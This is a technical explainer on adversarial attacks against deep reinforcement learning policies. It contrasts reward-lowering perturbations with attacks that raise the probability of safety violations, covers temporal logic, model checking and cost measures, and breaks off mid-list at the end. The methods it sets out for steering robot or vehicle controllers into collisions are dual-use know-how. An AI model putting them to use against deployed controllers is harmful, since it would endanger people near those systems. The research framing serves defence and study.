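# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning that target a safety property instead of reward

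## How attackers alter what a trained policy observes

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. A program takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and Go, control robots, and drive cars. A small change to the network's input can sharply change the action it chooses. In an adversarial attack, an attacker makes a small change calculated to make the trained network choose badly.

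Most published attacks search for the alteration that reduces the network's reward the most. A smaller body of work tries to make a particular failure, such as a collision, more likely, regardless of the effect on reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five things that attackers can tamper with: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Attacks on safety properties grew out of attacks on observations and take most of their methods from them.

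### Policies, return and deep Q-learning

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

For example, a delivery robot might work in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. A parcel lies on one of squares 1 to 4, and square 5 opens onto a stairwell. The state gives the robot's square and then the parcel's, so (4, 3) means the robot is on square 4 and the parcel is on square 3. The actions are left and right. The robot moves as commanded nine times in ten; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is. Reaching the parcel earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. Reaching square 5 also ends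 the episode but earns nothing.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards a policy collects in an episode. These rewards are usually discounted, which means a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in (1, 3) and never slips gets its reward of 10 on the second move, for a return of 9. Slips make the return vary from run to run, so training aims to maximize its average, the expected return.

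Deep Q-learning finds a good policy by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. In (4, 3), the Q-value of left is about 9.89 and the Q-value of right is about 0.89, because moving right takes the robot into the stairwell unless it slips and gets another try. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q-values. Training replays stored steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The trained policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, which in the corridor means moving towards the parcel.

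### The observation attack, step by step

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack a trained policy by feeding it altered inputs at test time. The policy under attack is the victim, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the general form of such an attack. At each time step:

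1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. The attacker replaces the observation of s with an altered one, ŝ.
3. The victim outputs the action that its policy assigns to ŝ.
4. The environment moves to its next true state from s, not from ŝ, under that action.

Suppose the corridor is in state (4, 3) and the attacker reports (3, 4). The victim moves right, which would fetch the parcel if the report were true. But the robot is actually on square 4, so it rolls into the stairwell. If the wheels slip, the attacker sends the same false report again. The attacker hasn't changed the corridor, and the victim has applied its policy correctly to a false input. In longer tasks the damage accumulates, because each wrong action changes the true state in which the next step begins.

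The problem would be trivial if an attacker could report anything, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one coordinate of the observation. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change, maxᵢ |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε. The false report (3, 4) changes each coordinate by one, so it fits a budget of ε = 1. But in state (4, 1), no report within that budget places the parcel to the robot's right.

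A value of ε means little without its units. For Atari games, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 1/255, a single grey level. For simulated walking robots, they used values such as 0.05 and 0.075 on normalised coordinates. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the bound to raw sensor coordinates, so each value of ε is specific to its environment. Some researchers limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each coordinate.

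### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients through the network. A black-box attacker has neither, so it usually trains a substitute policy on the same task, computes perturbations against the substitute, and relies on them to fool the victim too. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture and the training algorithm but not the weights. Huang and colleagues tested this case, which they called black-box, along with a harder one in which the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm either. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games, perturbations computed against a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered the return significantly.

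In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their DQN victim scored about 356 points on the Atari game Breakout when unattacked. A simple gradient attack cut the score to 34 with white-box access and to 118 through a substitute for the victim. Their black-box attacker could still practise in the unattacked environment. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* has less access, with only recordings of safe runs of the task, not necessarily made by the victim, and no chance to query the victim beyond its normal operation.

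### Computing the perturbation

The commonest recipe comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the altered input as

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the true input, θ the network's weights, y the correct answer and J a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each coordinate, which direction raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign and moves every coordinate by the full ε. If the loss were linear in x, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

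A policy has no list of correct answers, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim already plays well and used its preferred action as y. A DQN outputs a single best action, which stays the same under almost any tiny change of input, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used the softmax function to convert the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack, without changing the victim's behaviour. In the corridor, the loss at (4, 3) should rise as the robot's reported square falls and the parcel's rises. FGSM with ε = 1 then yields the report (3, 4).

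On four Atari games, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. A change that small disappears when the image is rounded to 8-bit pixel values, so an attacker would have to insert it after the rounding.

FGSM trusts one gradient, taken at the true input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

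xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵏ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back into it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were nearly the same, which suggests that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255 took a DQN at Pong from 21, the best possible score, to −21, the worst.

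But a higher loss does not always mean a lower return. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on a simulated lunar lander and expressed the return, averaged over a range of budgets, as a fraction of the unattacked return. A DQN kept 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD, so FGSM did more harm despite being the cruder method. PGD did more harm to a victim trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, which kept 0.97 under FGSM and 0.59 under PGD. Both methods push the victim away from its preferred action without taking reward into account, and how far the return falls depends on the action the victim takes instead.

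The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues devised, makes this indifference explicit. It searches the permitted region for the observation ŝ that maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the victim's action distribution at s and at ŝ. For the Gaussian policies common in robot control, with covariance Σ fixed and mean action μ, this amounts to maximising

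(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

At ŝ = s the gradient of this expression is zero, so the search needs random noise to get started. The justification for the attack is a theorem in the same paper, which shows that the return an attacker can take away is at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the action distribution. This is only an upper limit, so a large change in action may still reduce the return only slightly. On a simulated hopping robot at ε = 0.075, MAD cut the average return from 3,168 to 1,505, while random noise left it at 2,915. On a walking robot at ε = 0.05, MAD lowered it only from 4,620 to 4,469, no better than noise.

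### Return as the usual target

Another of Zhang and colleagues' attacks reduced the return on that same walking robot to 914. The attacker uses the victim's behaviour to train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of an action in a state. The attacker then searches for the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest estimated future reward in the true state. This attack is fully reward-focused because it chooses perturbations to lower the victim's expected return.

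The ideal version of such an attack has an exact description. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed victim and an attacker who responds only to the current state, a worst attack exists and needs no randomness. The expected return V that it leaves the victim satisfies

V(s) = min over permitted ŝ of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where π is the victim's policy, p the transition function and R the reward. The false observation appears only inside the policy; the transitions and rewards follow the true state. In the corridor, V(4, 3) is zero.

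Solving this equation requires the transition probabilities, which attackers rarely have, so many use reinforcement learning to approximate the solution. *CIVA* (2026) describes one widely used method, PA-AD, as a second policy that outputs perturbations within the budget and receives the negative of the victim's reward.

Lowering the victim's reward is still the standard objective. He and colleagues define their attacker's aim as minimising the victim's expected cumulative reward, and rank attacks by the victim's remaining score. Their own method uses a transformer, a network suited to sequences, so that each perturbation takes account of the earlier ones. It cut the Breakout DQN's score from 356 to 6.6. In its experiments, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant of FGSM that aims the gradient step at the action that most lowers the expected return.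 MAD also remains in use as a baseline, although *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly aim to increase safety violations.

### Early attacks with other targets

Attackers began to target something other than return in 2017, the same year that Huang and colleagues published. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Lin, Hong and colleagues, presented the enchanting attack, which lures the victim to a state the attacker chooses. The attacker first trains a model that predicts future video frames from a sequence of actions. A planner then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frame is closest to the target, and samples again around those. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again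 from the resulting state.

In three of five Atari games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in the two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the video predictions were less accurate. The paper suggests that the method could steer a self-driving car into an obstacle, but its experiments did not test anything similar. They generated targets by playing random actions and recording the resulting game state. The attack also needs one specific target frame, whereas a collision can happen in many different states.

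Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, let the attacker choose an arbitrary reward function instead of a target state. They noted that a reward is more flexible than a target state and can encode one. They placed a perturbation network in front of a victim DQN, froze the victim's weights, and trained the combination as a single DQN on the new reward. Training the perturbation network requires white-box access to the victim. They tested the attack on Pong, with a reward of one point each time the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line. Without the attack, eight victims trained to win the game collected about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they matched networks trained from scratch on the new reward.

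Other attacks alter the victim's actions instead of its observations. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to perturb the victim's actions so that a simulated robot would move to a location chosen by the attacker. The adversary practised on a working copy of the victim and needed no access to its weights. In the simpler of two environments, the most successful version brought the robot to the attacker's goal about 11 times per episode, while the robot reached its proper goal less than once. With a car-like robot, the counts were 5.5 for the attacker's goal and 4.7 for the proper one. Unlike observation attacks, action attacks let the victim see the true state, so it can correct its course at the next step.

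By 2020, attackers could target a state, a reward function or a location. None of these attacks targeted a temporal logic formula, which is a precise statement about how a run unfolds over time, such as "a collision occurs within 100 steps". Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* that no earlier work had let an attacker target such a formula.

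Imposing a reward comes closest to targeting a safety property. In the corridor, if the reward is 1 for reaching the stairwell and 0 for everything else, the expected undiscounted return equals the probability of a fall. But a reward that depends only on the current state cannot reflect the order of events unless the state records what has already happened. In an example from Gross and colleagues, existing attacks could stop a taxi from delivering passengers, but the attacker could not choose whether to make it more likely that the taxi never picks the passenger up or that the passenger gets in and never arrives.

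## How a safety property is written down and given a value

To make a particular failure more likely, an attacker needs a number that measures it. Researchers use the probability that a run satisfies a temporal logic formula, the expected sum of a safety cost, or a robustness score, which measures how close a single run came to breaking a rule. The same attack can increase the danger by one of these measures and reduce it by another.

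### Temporal logic formulas

A temporal logic formula starts from labels, which are conditions that hold or fail in a single state. In the corridor, "fall" holds when the robot is on square 5, and "parcel" holds when the robot and the parcel share a square. Temporal operators turn labels into statements about a whole run. PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for the model checker PRISM, defines the main ones, which look like this in the corridor:

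- F fall ("eventually"): the robot falls at some point in the run.
- G ¬fall ("always", with ¬ for "not"): the robot never falls.
- ¬fall U parcel ("until"): the robot reaches the parcel and has not fallen at any point before that.

"Until" requires the second condition to come true. A robot that rolls back and forth forever without reaching the parcel violates ¬fall U parcel, although it never falls. PRISM also has a "weak until", which this run would satisfy.

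A time bound limits the number of steps. For example, P(F≤100 collision) is the probability that a collision occurs within the first 100 steps. Gross and colleagues used this formula for a policy that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid, and the probability without an attack was 0.1. For a policy that runs a small electricity network, P(F≤100 blackout) was 0.2. This probability is the property value, which a property-targeted attack tries to change.

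These formulas come from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula includes a bound on the probability, as in P≤0.01(F collision), and is either true or false. Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that PCTL does not formally permit a query without the bound, though model checkers will evaluate one. The resulting probability determines whether each bounded version is true. For example, a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82 satisfies P≥0.8(F goal) but violates P≥0.9(F goal).

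### From policy and environment to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process does not determine any of these probabilities by itself, because it leaves the choice of actions open. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* gives the example of a system that can attempt a task by a safe procedure or a risky one. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts. The risky one either succeeds or fails completely, each with probability 0.5. The probability that the first attempt ends in failure is therefore 0 if the system chooses the safe procedure and 0.5 if it chooses the risky one.

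Fixing a policy removes the choice. What remains is the induced Markov chain, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states:

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

If the policy depends only on the current state, the chain has no more states than the original process. If the policy has a memory, each state of the chain must also include the contents of that memory.

Suppose the parcel is on square 2 and a badly trained robot chooses left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 wherever it is. Let x₃ and x₄ be the probabilities that it eventually falls, starting from squares 3 and 4. Its wheels still slip one time in ten, so

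x₄ = 0.1x₄ + 0.9(0.8x₃ + 0.2 · 1)

x₃ = 0.1x₃ + 0.9(0.8 · 0 + 0.2x₄).

The 1 stands for the stairwell, where the fall has happened, and the 0 stands for the parcel, which ends the episode safely. The solution is x₄ = 5/21 (about 0.24) and x₃ = 1/21 (about 0.05).

In any finite chain, the probability of reaching the target is 1 in the target states, 0 in states that cannot reach the target, and Σₛ′ T(s, s′)xₛ′ everywhere else. The zeros must be set first, because a state that leads only to itself would otherwise contribute the equation x = x, which any number solves. For "until", the probability is also 0 in any state where the first condition has failed and the second does not hold. For "always", the probability is 1 minus that of the opposite event, so the robot on square 4 stays out of the stairwell with probability 0.76.

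If the property has a time bound, its probability can be calculated by repeated substitution instead of by solving the equations. The calculation starts with a value of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, then applies the right-hand sides of the equations once for each permitted step. The probability of a fall from square 4 is 0.18 within one step, 0.198 within two and about 0.223 within three, and it approaches 0.24 as the bound grows.

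### PRISM, Storm and COOL-MC

Model checking computes such values from a full model of the system. The alternative is to simulate many runs and count the failures, which works poorly when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 simulated runs will contain no failure about 90% of the time. A model checker analyzes the whole chain, so its answer has only a small numerical error.

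PRISM is a model checker, but researchers in this field mostly use its modelling language, to describe the environment's variables and when each action is available. Storm, another model checker, reads models in that language and computes probabilities and expected rewards for Markov chains and Markov decision processes. When a model leaves some choices open, both tools can return the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making those choices. Later sections use these values to find the worst attack.

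COOL-MC connects a trained neural network to Storm. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, gets an action from the network, adds to its model only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. Users write the collision query as P=? [F<=100 COLLISION=true].

Leaving out everything the policy never reaches can make the model much smaller. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a taxi environment has 8,576 states, while the chain induced by the trained policy has 252. On a 10 × 10 collision-avoidance grid, the reduction was mostly in transitions, from about 119 million to 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of RAM, Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the induced chain, which took COOL-MC 52 minutes to build. On a 12 × 12 grid, checking the induced chain failed too.

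The method needs only the neural network's outputs, so the network's size doesn't limit it. But *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), which covers policies that choose actions at random, requires a policy without memory and an environment with discrete states and actions. To apply the method to a robot arm with continuous joint angles, someone must first divide the angles into steps.

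The computed probability also depends on the model being accurate. COOL-MC lets a user train a policy in one simulator and check it in a separately written PRISM model, and it assumes no formal relation between the two. If they differ, the probability may be wrong for the simulator even though it is exact for the PRISM model. The same caution applies to *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), where the property is a patient's survival.

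### The taxi queries need a richer logic

Gross and colleagues describe all the queries in their attack experiments as PCTL. Apart from the missing probability bound, that is right for collisions, blackouts and bankruptcy, and for P(F(empty ∧ pass)), the probability that a taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board (∧ means "and"). It is not right for this one, which they label a deadlock:

P(fuel ≥ 4 U (G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass))).

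This is the probability that the fuel level stays at 4 or more until some moment after which the taxi drives around forever, with one job done, fuel in the tank and a passenger on board. In PCTL, both sides of "until" must be conditions that are true or false in a given state. The "always" part is not such a condition, because whether it holds depends on the rest of the run. The paper's grammar does allow the nesting because, unlike standard PCTL, it puts statements about runs on both sides of "until". Another taxi query, about running out of fuel after a visit to the petrol station, nests one "until" inside another.

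PCTL allows "always" inside "until" only if the inner formula has its own probability operator, as in

fuel ≥ 4 U P≥1(G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass)).

This requirement is stricter because the fuel must stay at 4 or more until the taxi reaches a state from which the deadlock is certain, not just until the deadlock begins, as in the published query. Rewriting the query to fit PCTL could therefore lower its value.

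The published query belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which lets temporal operators nest freely. PCTL*, a larger logic that PRISM supports, contains both PCTL and LTL. Storm 1.7.0 (2022) added support for step-bounded "until" in LTL formulas, and Gross and colleagues used version 1.7.1. Their taxi values are therefore well defined and computable, even though the paper gives the logic the wrong name.

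For LTL, the model checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the formula the run has fulfilled so far. It then pairs every state of the chain with every state of the automaton and solves the same kind of linear equations on the resulting larger chain.

### Expected safety cost

Few realistic robots come with a complete discrete model. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains policies to collect reward while limiting harm, uses a measure that an algorithm can estimate from experience alone. Its standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary Markov decision process with a second signal, the safety cost. In the version used by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, the cost c of each step lies between 0 and a maximum Cₘ, and is positive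 when the step violates the constraint. The expected safety cost of a policy π is

V_c(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those with V_c(π) ≤ κ, where κ is a limit set by the designer. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed κ by a wide margin in some episodes.

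The meaning of the expected cost depends on which events the designer assigns a cost to. If only entering the stairwell has a cost of 1, the corridor robot's expected undiscounted cost from square 4 is its probability of falling, 0.24. If instead each step that begins on square 4, next to the stairwell, has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 1.32, the average number of steps the robot takes from that square. A robot could incur this cost without ever falling.

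An attacker can estimate the expected cost by averaging over recorded runs or by training a critic to predict future cost. If a full model exists, Storm can compute the expected cost by solving linear equations like those above, with each step's cost added to the right-hand side.

### The robustness score

Both measures so far treat a near miss and a wide miss alike, unless the designer writes a cost that separates them. Signal temporal logic keeps the distance. In place of labels, it uses inequalities between measured quantities, such as "the distance to the hazard exceeds its radius". Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the task of a simulated robot that must reach a goal and avoid hazards as

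F(d_g < r_g) ∧ G(d_c > r_c),

where d_g is the distance to the goal, d_c the distance to the closest hazard, and r_g and r_c their radii. The formula gives every trajectory a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. The score follows from a few rules:

- An inequality scores its margin, so d_c > r_c scores d_c − r_c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
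- "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, and "or" the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" the maximum.
- "Until" considers each moment at which the second condition might come true. It takes the smaller of the second condition's score at that moment and the first condition's lowest score before it, and then keeps the best result over all moments.

Take a goal radius of 0.3 metres, a hazard radius of 0.5 metres and a trajectory of five steps:

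| Step | d_g | r_g − d_g | d_c | d_c − r_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The "eventually" part scores 0.2, the maximum of the third column. The "always" part scores 0.1, the minimum of the last column. The whole formula scores the smaller of the two, 0.1, so the robot completed its task with 10 centimetres to spare. If an attack had brought it 20 centimetres closer to the hazard at step 2, the score would have been −0.1.

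The score changes gradually as the robot approaches the hazard, so an attacker can use it as a guide before any violation has occurred. But the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a run that grazes the hazard once scores the same as one that stays at that depth throughout. Combining different quantities also causes problems. Another task from Jiang and colleagues combines a condition on a car's speed with one on its distance from a wall, so the minimum compares a margin in speed with a margin in distance. Changing the units can change which margin sets the score.

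A robustness score describes one trajectory, so measuring a policy requires an average or a count over many trajectories. Jiang and colleagues train their policies on the score but report attack results as a violation rate, the percentage of runs in which the victim breaks the safety constraint. Before any attack, the rate was below 2% in every environment they used. As the number of test runs grows, this percentage approaches the probability of violation, which is a property value.

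### When the measures disagree

In this example, three policies each run for 100 episodes of 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard. Policy A spends all of one episode in the hazard and never enters it in the other 99. Policy B spends one step in the hazard in every episode. Policy C spends 20 steps in the hazard in each of two episodes. A goes one metre into the hazard, B one centimetre and C ten centimetres. In every episode without a violation, the policy stays at least half a metre away from the hazard. The scores below are for the safety rule alone.

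| Policy | Mean cost | Episodes with a violation | Mean robustness score | Lowest robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% | 0.485 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 100% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.4 | 2% | 0.488 | −0.1 |

A and B have the same mean cost, although B violates the constraint a hundred times as often. By the lowest score, A is the most dangerous policy and B is the least. An attack that turned A into C would double the probability of a violation but cut the mean cost by 60%, so an attacker who tracked only the mean cost would count it as a failure.

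The mean robustness score can also hide violations altogether. A's 99 clean episodes outweigh its disastrous one, so its mean is comfortably positive.

Cost and probability do constrain each other. Let C be the total undiscounted cost of an episode, and suppose each step's cost is a whole number, zero or more. An episode with a violation then has C ≥ 1, and an episode without one has C = 0. Let I equal 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. In both cases I ≤ C, and taking averages of both sides gives

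P(violation) = E[I] ≤ E[C].

An expected cost of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, but the bound is uninformative once the expected cost reaches 1. If the smallest positive cost is m instead of 1, the bound becomes E[C]/m.

The mean cost also gives a lower bound on the probability of a violation. An episode of N steps, each costing at most Cₘ, cannot cost more than N·Cₘ, so P(violation) ≥ E[C]/(N·Cₘ). With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a mean cost of 1 per episode, the probability can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Policies A and B are at the two ends of that range. The mean cost equals the probability if every episode ends at its first violation and that violation costs 1, though ending episodes early can also lower the total cost.

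With discounting, the expected cost can fall below the probability of a violation, so it is no longer an upper bound on that probability. For example, with γ = 0.99, a policy that always collides on the last of 100 steps has an expected discounted cost of about 0.37 and a collision probability of 100%.

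## Why lowering reward and violating safety are different aims

Different safety measures can rank the same attacks differently, and any of them can give a different ranking from return. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where it can keep to its planned route, wait, or take a shortcut through traffic. The attacker can make the robot choose any of these actions by giving it a false observation within the budget.

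- The planned route brings an average return of 8, with a collision probability of 0.01.
- Waiting brings a return of 0 and no risk of collision.
- The shortcut brings a return of 12 with probability 0.7. Otherwise the robot collides and gets 0, so the average is 8.4.

Without an attack, the robot keeps to its planned route. A reward-focused attacker makes it wait, because waiting cuts the return from 8 to 0. Waiting also cuts the collision probability to 0, so this attack makes the robot safer. A property-targeted attacker who wants a collision makes the robot take the shortcut, which raises the collision probability thirtyfold compared with the planned route and also raises the average return.

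A robot trained on this reward alone would take the shortcut even without an attacker. It keeps to the planned route only because its designer also limits the risk of collision. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it breaks the limit but earns more reward than the best safe policy, as taking the shortcut does.

### How large a collision penalty would have to be

The designer could instead subtract a penalty C from the return for each collision. The average returns would then be 8 − 0.01C for the planned route, 0 for waiting and 8.4 − 0.3C for the shortcut.

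| Action | No penalty | C = 10 | C = 28 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 8 | 7.9 | 7.72 | 7.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 8.4 | 5.4 | 0 | −6.6 |

The shortcut becomes worse than waiting when 0.3C exceeds 8.4, which happens when C is above 28. Above that value, the reward-focused attacker also picks the shortcut, so the two attacks are the same.

A much smaller penalty is enough to train the robot properly. The shortcut becomes worse for the robot than the planned route once 0.29C exceeds 0.4, at about C = 1.4. With C = 10, the robot learns to avoid the shortcut, but an attacker who minimises its return still makes it wait. A designer can therefore choose a penalty that produces a safe robot but learn nothing about collisions from testing it with attacks that minimise its return.

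More generally, let the most dangerous action have average return R₁ and collision probability p₁, and let a safer action have R₂ and p₂. The dangerous action has the lower penalised return when

C > (R₁ − R₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

The penalty must be large enough for this to hold for every safer action that the attacker can induce, so the threshold depends on the environment and the perturbation budget. If no permitted observation made the robot wait, a penalty of 1.4 would be enough. If the shortcut kept its average return of 8.4 but led to a collision only 3% of the time, the threshold would be 280.

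Safe reinforcement learning methods that adjust the weight on cost during training do not solve the problem, because the weight can stop rising well short of the threshold. Liu and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as a weight chosen by hand, which requires good knowledge of the task. They add that the combined score is hard to interpret because it does not show whether the robot is slow or dangerous.

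### A violation as the attacker's own reward

Gross and colleagues give a broader reason for targeting formulas. They argue that rewards generally cannot express complex safety requirements, so loss of reward is too crude a target. The junction example shows that the victim's reward can be too crude, but the attacker can write a different reward.

If the attacker gets a reward of 1 when a run first enters a bad state and 0 at every other step, with no discount, its return is 1 for a run that reaches a bad state and 0 for any other run. Its expected return therefore equals the probability of reaching a bad state. At the junction, this is 0.01 for the planned route, 0 for waiting and 0.3 for the shortcut. The reward must come only on the first entry, because otherwise a robot that entered the hazard three times would count as three violations.

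Liu and colleagues modeled the attacker's task as a separate Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and the victim's fixed policy π is part of the environment. When the attacker reports ŝ in true state s, the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a). A large negative reward for any report outside the budget keeps the attacker within it. They used this construction for the victim's reward and for its safety cost, but it works with any reward defined on states and actions.

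Other simple formulas need only small changes. For P(F≤100 collision), the attacker ignores collisions after step 100. For "until", the attacker's reward is 1 when the second condition comes true, and the run ends if the first condition fails before that. The corridor robot's own reward has this form, so with no discount, its expected return is ten times the probability of ¬fall U parcel.

The equality doesn't hold with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a certain collision on the 100th step is worth 0.37 to the attacker, while a 50% chance of a collision on the first step is worth 0.5. The attacker would therefore choose the less likely collision. A discount factor above about 0.993 would correct this choice, but the value needed depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning attacker usually doesn't know.

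*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without knowing the transition probabilities, no one can translate reachability or safety into discounted reward and guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the property. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, though, the attacker can leave out the discount.

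In one of Gross and colleagues' experiments, the reward and the property match. In their simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, a chicken earns 1 for crossing a road, and the episode ends when it gets across or a car hits it. The expected return therefore equals the probability that the chicken eventually crosses, P(F crossed). They measured how much an attack on each pixel changed the return and, separately, how much it changed that probability. Pixels along the chicken's path were the most important by both measures. Even here, a low return does not necessarily mean an accident, because a chicken that never starts crossing also earns nothing.

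### Tracking the order of events with an automaton

Some properties depend on what happened earlier in the run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can stay put or drive to the station, and from the station it drives back.

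If the reward depends only on the current state, action and next state, a car that visits the station once and then stays put forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits it, because a single trip doesn't change an infinite average. So no such reward can make every policy with the best average also satisfy the task. Using total reward instead doesn't help, because if one round trip earns r, two earn 2r, so exactly one trip can never be the unique best choice.

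A small automaton solves the problem by using three states to track whether the car has visited the station zero times, once or more than once. If the reward is 1 for each step in the one-visit state and 0 otherwise, a car that visits exactly once earns a long-run average of 1, and any other car earns 0. A reward function with an internal state like this is called a reward machine.

The same device turns a temporal logic formula into a target for an attacker. The attacker pairs each true state s with the automaton's state q, as a model checker does for LTL. In this product, a formula that a finite run can fulfil becomes the event of reaching an accepting state. Its highest probability under attack is the smallest non-negative solution of

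V(s, q) = max over permitted ŝ of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, q′),

with V = 1 in accepting states, where q′ is the automaton's state after the run reaches s′. This is the equation for the worst reward-focused attack with a maximum in place of the minimum, no discount, and a value for success in place of the victim's reward.

The victim still receives an ordinary observation and has no access to q. The attacker needs q because the best false observation can depend on it. For example, to make a taxi run out of fuel after visiting the petrol station, an attacker must first steer it to the station and then keep it from refuelling in time. The best false observation at the same street corner may therefore differ before and after the visit.

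The taxi's deadlock query, P(fuel ≥ 4 U (G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass))), takes one more step because no finite run can fulfil it. Call the three conditions inside G the trap. An automaton for this formula needs to distinguish three situations:

- **Waiting:** the fuel level has never dropped below 4.
- **Committed:** the level has dropped below 4, and the trap has held at every step since the drop, including the step of the drop itself.
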